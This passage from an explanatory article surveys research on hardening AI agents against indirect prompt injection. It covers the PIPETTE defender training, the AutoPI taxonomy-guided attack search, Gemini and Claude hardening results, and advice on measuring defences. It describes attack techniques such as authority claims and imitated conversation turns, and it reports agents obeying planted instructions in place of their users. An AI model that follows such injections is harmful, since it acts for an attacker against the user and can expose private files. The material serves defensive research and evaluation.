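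According to Damianakis and Psounis (2026) in *AUTOPI*, two other studies support the explanation. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, found that models resisted unseen attacks better when their training data covered more techniques. The amount of data stayed the same, which rules out the number of attacks as the reason. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adding machine-written injections based mostly on two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

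### Resisting attacks while finishing the user's task

A defender can also learn the wrong behavior from good attacks. Standard reinforcement learning gives one score to the whole task. He and colleagues point out that an agent that obeys the attacker and an agent that stops halfway therefore both earn 0. Neither agent can tell from the score which step to change.

PIPETTE therefore trains the defender to make two checks before each action. The defender looks for instructions in the latest material and confirms that each planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. An email may supply an address for a task the user requested, but it can't add a task. CaMeL enforces a similar rule with code, while PIPETTE relies on the trained model to apply it, which is more flexible but doesn't guarantee that the rule will be followed.

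The developer also knows during training exactly where the injection is, and can use this to score individual tokens:

token score = log [ P(token | told to ignore the injection) / P(token | told to obey it) ]

A token's score is positive when a model that has been warned is more likely to produce it than a model told to obey the attacker, and negative when it is less likely. In one experiment on Qwen3-4B, training with only the overall reward reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 61.9% to 59.8%. Adding the two checks raised it to 60.8%, and adding the token scores raised it to 65.0%.

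The next table shows results for the search attack, with up to 248 tries on each of the 40 hard cases. The search attack was more successful than the other adaptive attack on every model. Meta SecAlign and SecOPD are rival training methods.

| Target model | Cases broken without added training | Cases broken with a rival method | Cases broken with PIPETTE | User tasks completed under attack, without and with PIPETTE |
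|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 5 (Meta SecAlign) | 1 | 32.5%, 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 | 12 (SecOPD) | 2 | 97.5%, 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 | – | 4 | 85.0%, 82.5% |

These results bear on the most demanding of the four claims, because the attacks adapted to each model and were not used in its training. The reductions for the two larger models are too large to be due to chance. The GPT-OSS result also shows the limits of OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, since that model had already been trained to rank instructions by source and still failed in 37 cases.

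The attacker was weak, though. It ran on a model with four billion parameters and used its standard prompts, with no instructions on how to beat PIPETTE. The search in Nasr et al.'s study broke every AgentDojo case against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, while this version broke only 7 of 40 against an undefended Llama. Llama may be too limited to carry out many of the attacker's tasks. He et al. expect a larger budget to break more cases. They also attacked only the original model when collecting training data, so PIPETTE can't find weaknesses that the training introduces.

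A defence can block most attacks and still keep an agent from completing users' tasks. ChatInject attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded 0.24% of the time with Meta's Prompt Guard and 1.43% with PIPETTE. But the agent completed only 16.2% of tasks with Prompt Guard, compared with 58.1% with PIPETTE and 31.9% with no defence. The system discards any text that Prompt Guard flags, so a mail assistant would lose genuine messages fetched with the injection.

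Prompt Guard caused no such loss when there was no attack, and the agent completed 63.9% of its tasks. Its protection varied by attack, however. ChatInject's success rate was near zero, but another fixed attack succeeded 31.2% of the time. Across five fixed attacks, the average success rate was 10.3% with Prompt Guard and 0.5% with PIPETTE.

### Searching by a list of techniques

PIPETTE's red model builds its list of techniques from its own successful attacks, so the list cannot show which techniques the model has never tried. Damianakis and Psounis instead start from PIAtlas, their human-prepared taxonomy, which divides injections by how their text is constructed into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 more specific variants. For example, one class covers imitating a trusted source, and another covers making the text hard for a filter to read.

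Their attacker, AutoPI, needs no training. In each scenario it tries a standard injection, then has a language model write a new one for each of the 132 variants. If these fail, a judge model explains why, and the attacker rewrites each failure up to three times while keeping the same technique. The search normally stops at its first success, but it can make up to 529 attempts (1 + 132 + 3 × 132).

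On AgentDojo, AutoPI's successful attacks on Qwen3.6-35B covered 31 of the 34 techniques, while none of the three other attackers covered more than 22. But AutoPI succeeded in only 42.9% of scenarios. Climbing the Hill, a red model that trains against increasingly robust targets, succeeded in 84.1% with the same amount of compute and covered 21 techniques. More than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority, so a developer who chose it for its higher success rate would get training data that mostly repeats that idea.

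AutoPI's success rate can also rise while the variety of its attacks falls. When it used its 529 attempts to rewrite only the standard injection, it broke 67.0% of scenarios but covered 20 techniques. Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result from ASPIRE, another red-teaming system. A search that concentrated on what already worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that kept exploring succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81.

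AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because the same taxonomy guides its search and measures its coverage. To address this, a separate model labeled every attack with its source hidden. Comparing equal numbers of successes reduced AutoPI's lead to 22.9 techniques against 20.4 for the best rival. On measures of variety that don't use the taxonomy, that rival matched or beat AutoPI across all scenarios, though AutoPI led on the scenarios that the standard injection couldn't break. AutoPI seems to produce more varied attacks, but the difference is smaller than the comparison of 31 with 22 suggests.

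Damianakis and Psounis haven't trained a defender on AutoPI's attacks, so their results concern the search for new attacks and don't yet show that training on those attacks hardens a model. They propose training models on equal-sized collections of attacks from different attackers, then testing them with an attacker that contributed to none of the collections.

The team also ran AutoPI against Claude Haiku 5.5, a current commercial model. AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios, the two rivals that attempted all 97 broke 5 each, and the standard injection alone broke 4. This is a strong result for Haiku, given that attackers from outside Anthropic made hundreds of adaptive attempts. The paper describes AutoPI's success rate on Haiku as 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', a difference of one or two scenarios. The team didn't attack Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6, because running four attackers for hundreds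 of attempts per scenario would have exceeded its budget.

### What Google learned from hardening Gemini

In 2025, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary, Google trained Gemini on a broad variety of attacks because it was concerned that a model trained on hand-written ones might not resist attacks it hadn't seen. Injections that attackers rewrote for a particular agent also succeeded substantially more often than fixed ones.

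Google has since changed what it rewards in red-teaming. Its 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a system that is rewarded for finding fundamentally different ways of manipulating a model rather than new wordings. PIPETTE's bonus uses the same idea, which Google has applied to its leading model. Damianakis and Psounis note that Google hasn't published its list of techniques or any coverage figures, so outsiders can't compare its system with others.

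An adaptive test can miss a serious weakness, so a developer needs to test individual techniques as well as run a general search. In Google's report, an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts per scenario broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios. Limited to one technique, which imitates the turns of a conversation, the attacker succeeded in 64%. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique in every scenario but evidently spent too many attempts on others.

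Training a model against one kind of injection can make it more vulnerable to another. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. A mail assistant with this weakness would resist a malicious email that it opened itself but follow the same email's instructions when the user copied it into the chat. Anthropic could catch this only by testing injections in pasted text, which the training hadn't covered.

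### Telling generalisation from a better fit to one attacker

If hardening carries over, an attacker that supplied none of the training data should also succeed less often. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of this kind by Gray Swan, the company behind the injection contests. Gray Swan collected 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal assistants and chose places in them where an outsider could plausibly add text. Its red model, Shade, wrote an injection for each place, and the target model continued the session from there.

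Using an outside attacker doesn't make different models' scores comparable. Shade was trained against Claude models, so the report advises caution when comparing results. A low success rate against another company's model might mean that the model is robust, or only that attacks developed on Claude work poorly on it. Testing with several unrelated attackers would help distinguish these explanations, particularly if at least one were trained against the target model.

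A developer should also state the attacker's resources, including how many attempts it had, how strong a model it ran on and whether it had information about the defence. A curve of attack success against number of attempts is better than a single figure because it shows whether the attacker was still finding new attacks when the test stopped.

Finally, the developer should record whether the agent finished the user's task. Help Net Security suggests asking vendors for this, the number of distinct techniques tested, and the results after hundreds of attempts. The task and attack results need to come from the same runs, because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in one session.

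On Qwen3.6-27B, for example, the agent trained with SecOPD finished 92.5% of users' tasks under the search attack, compared with 90.0% for PIPETTE. But the attacker succeeded in 30% of the SecOPD runs and 5% of the PIPETTE runs. The share of runs in which the user's task succeeded and the attack failed is therefore between 62.5% and 70% for SecOPD, and between 85% and 90% for PIPETTE. That share is the most useful number for someone who relies on the mail assistant, because it counts only the times the assistant delivers the summary without exposing private files.
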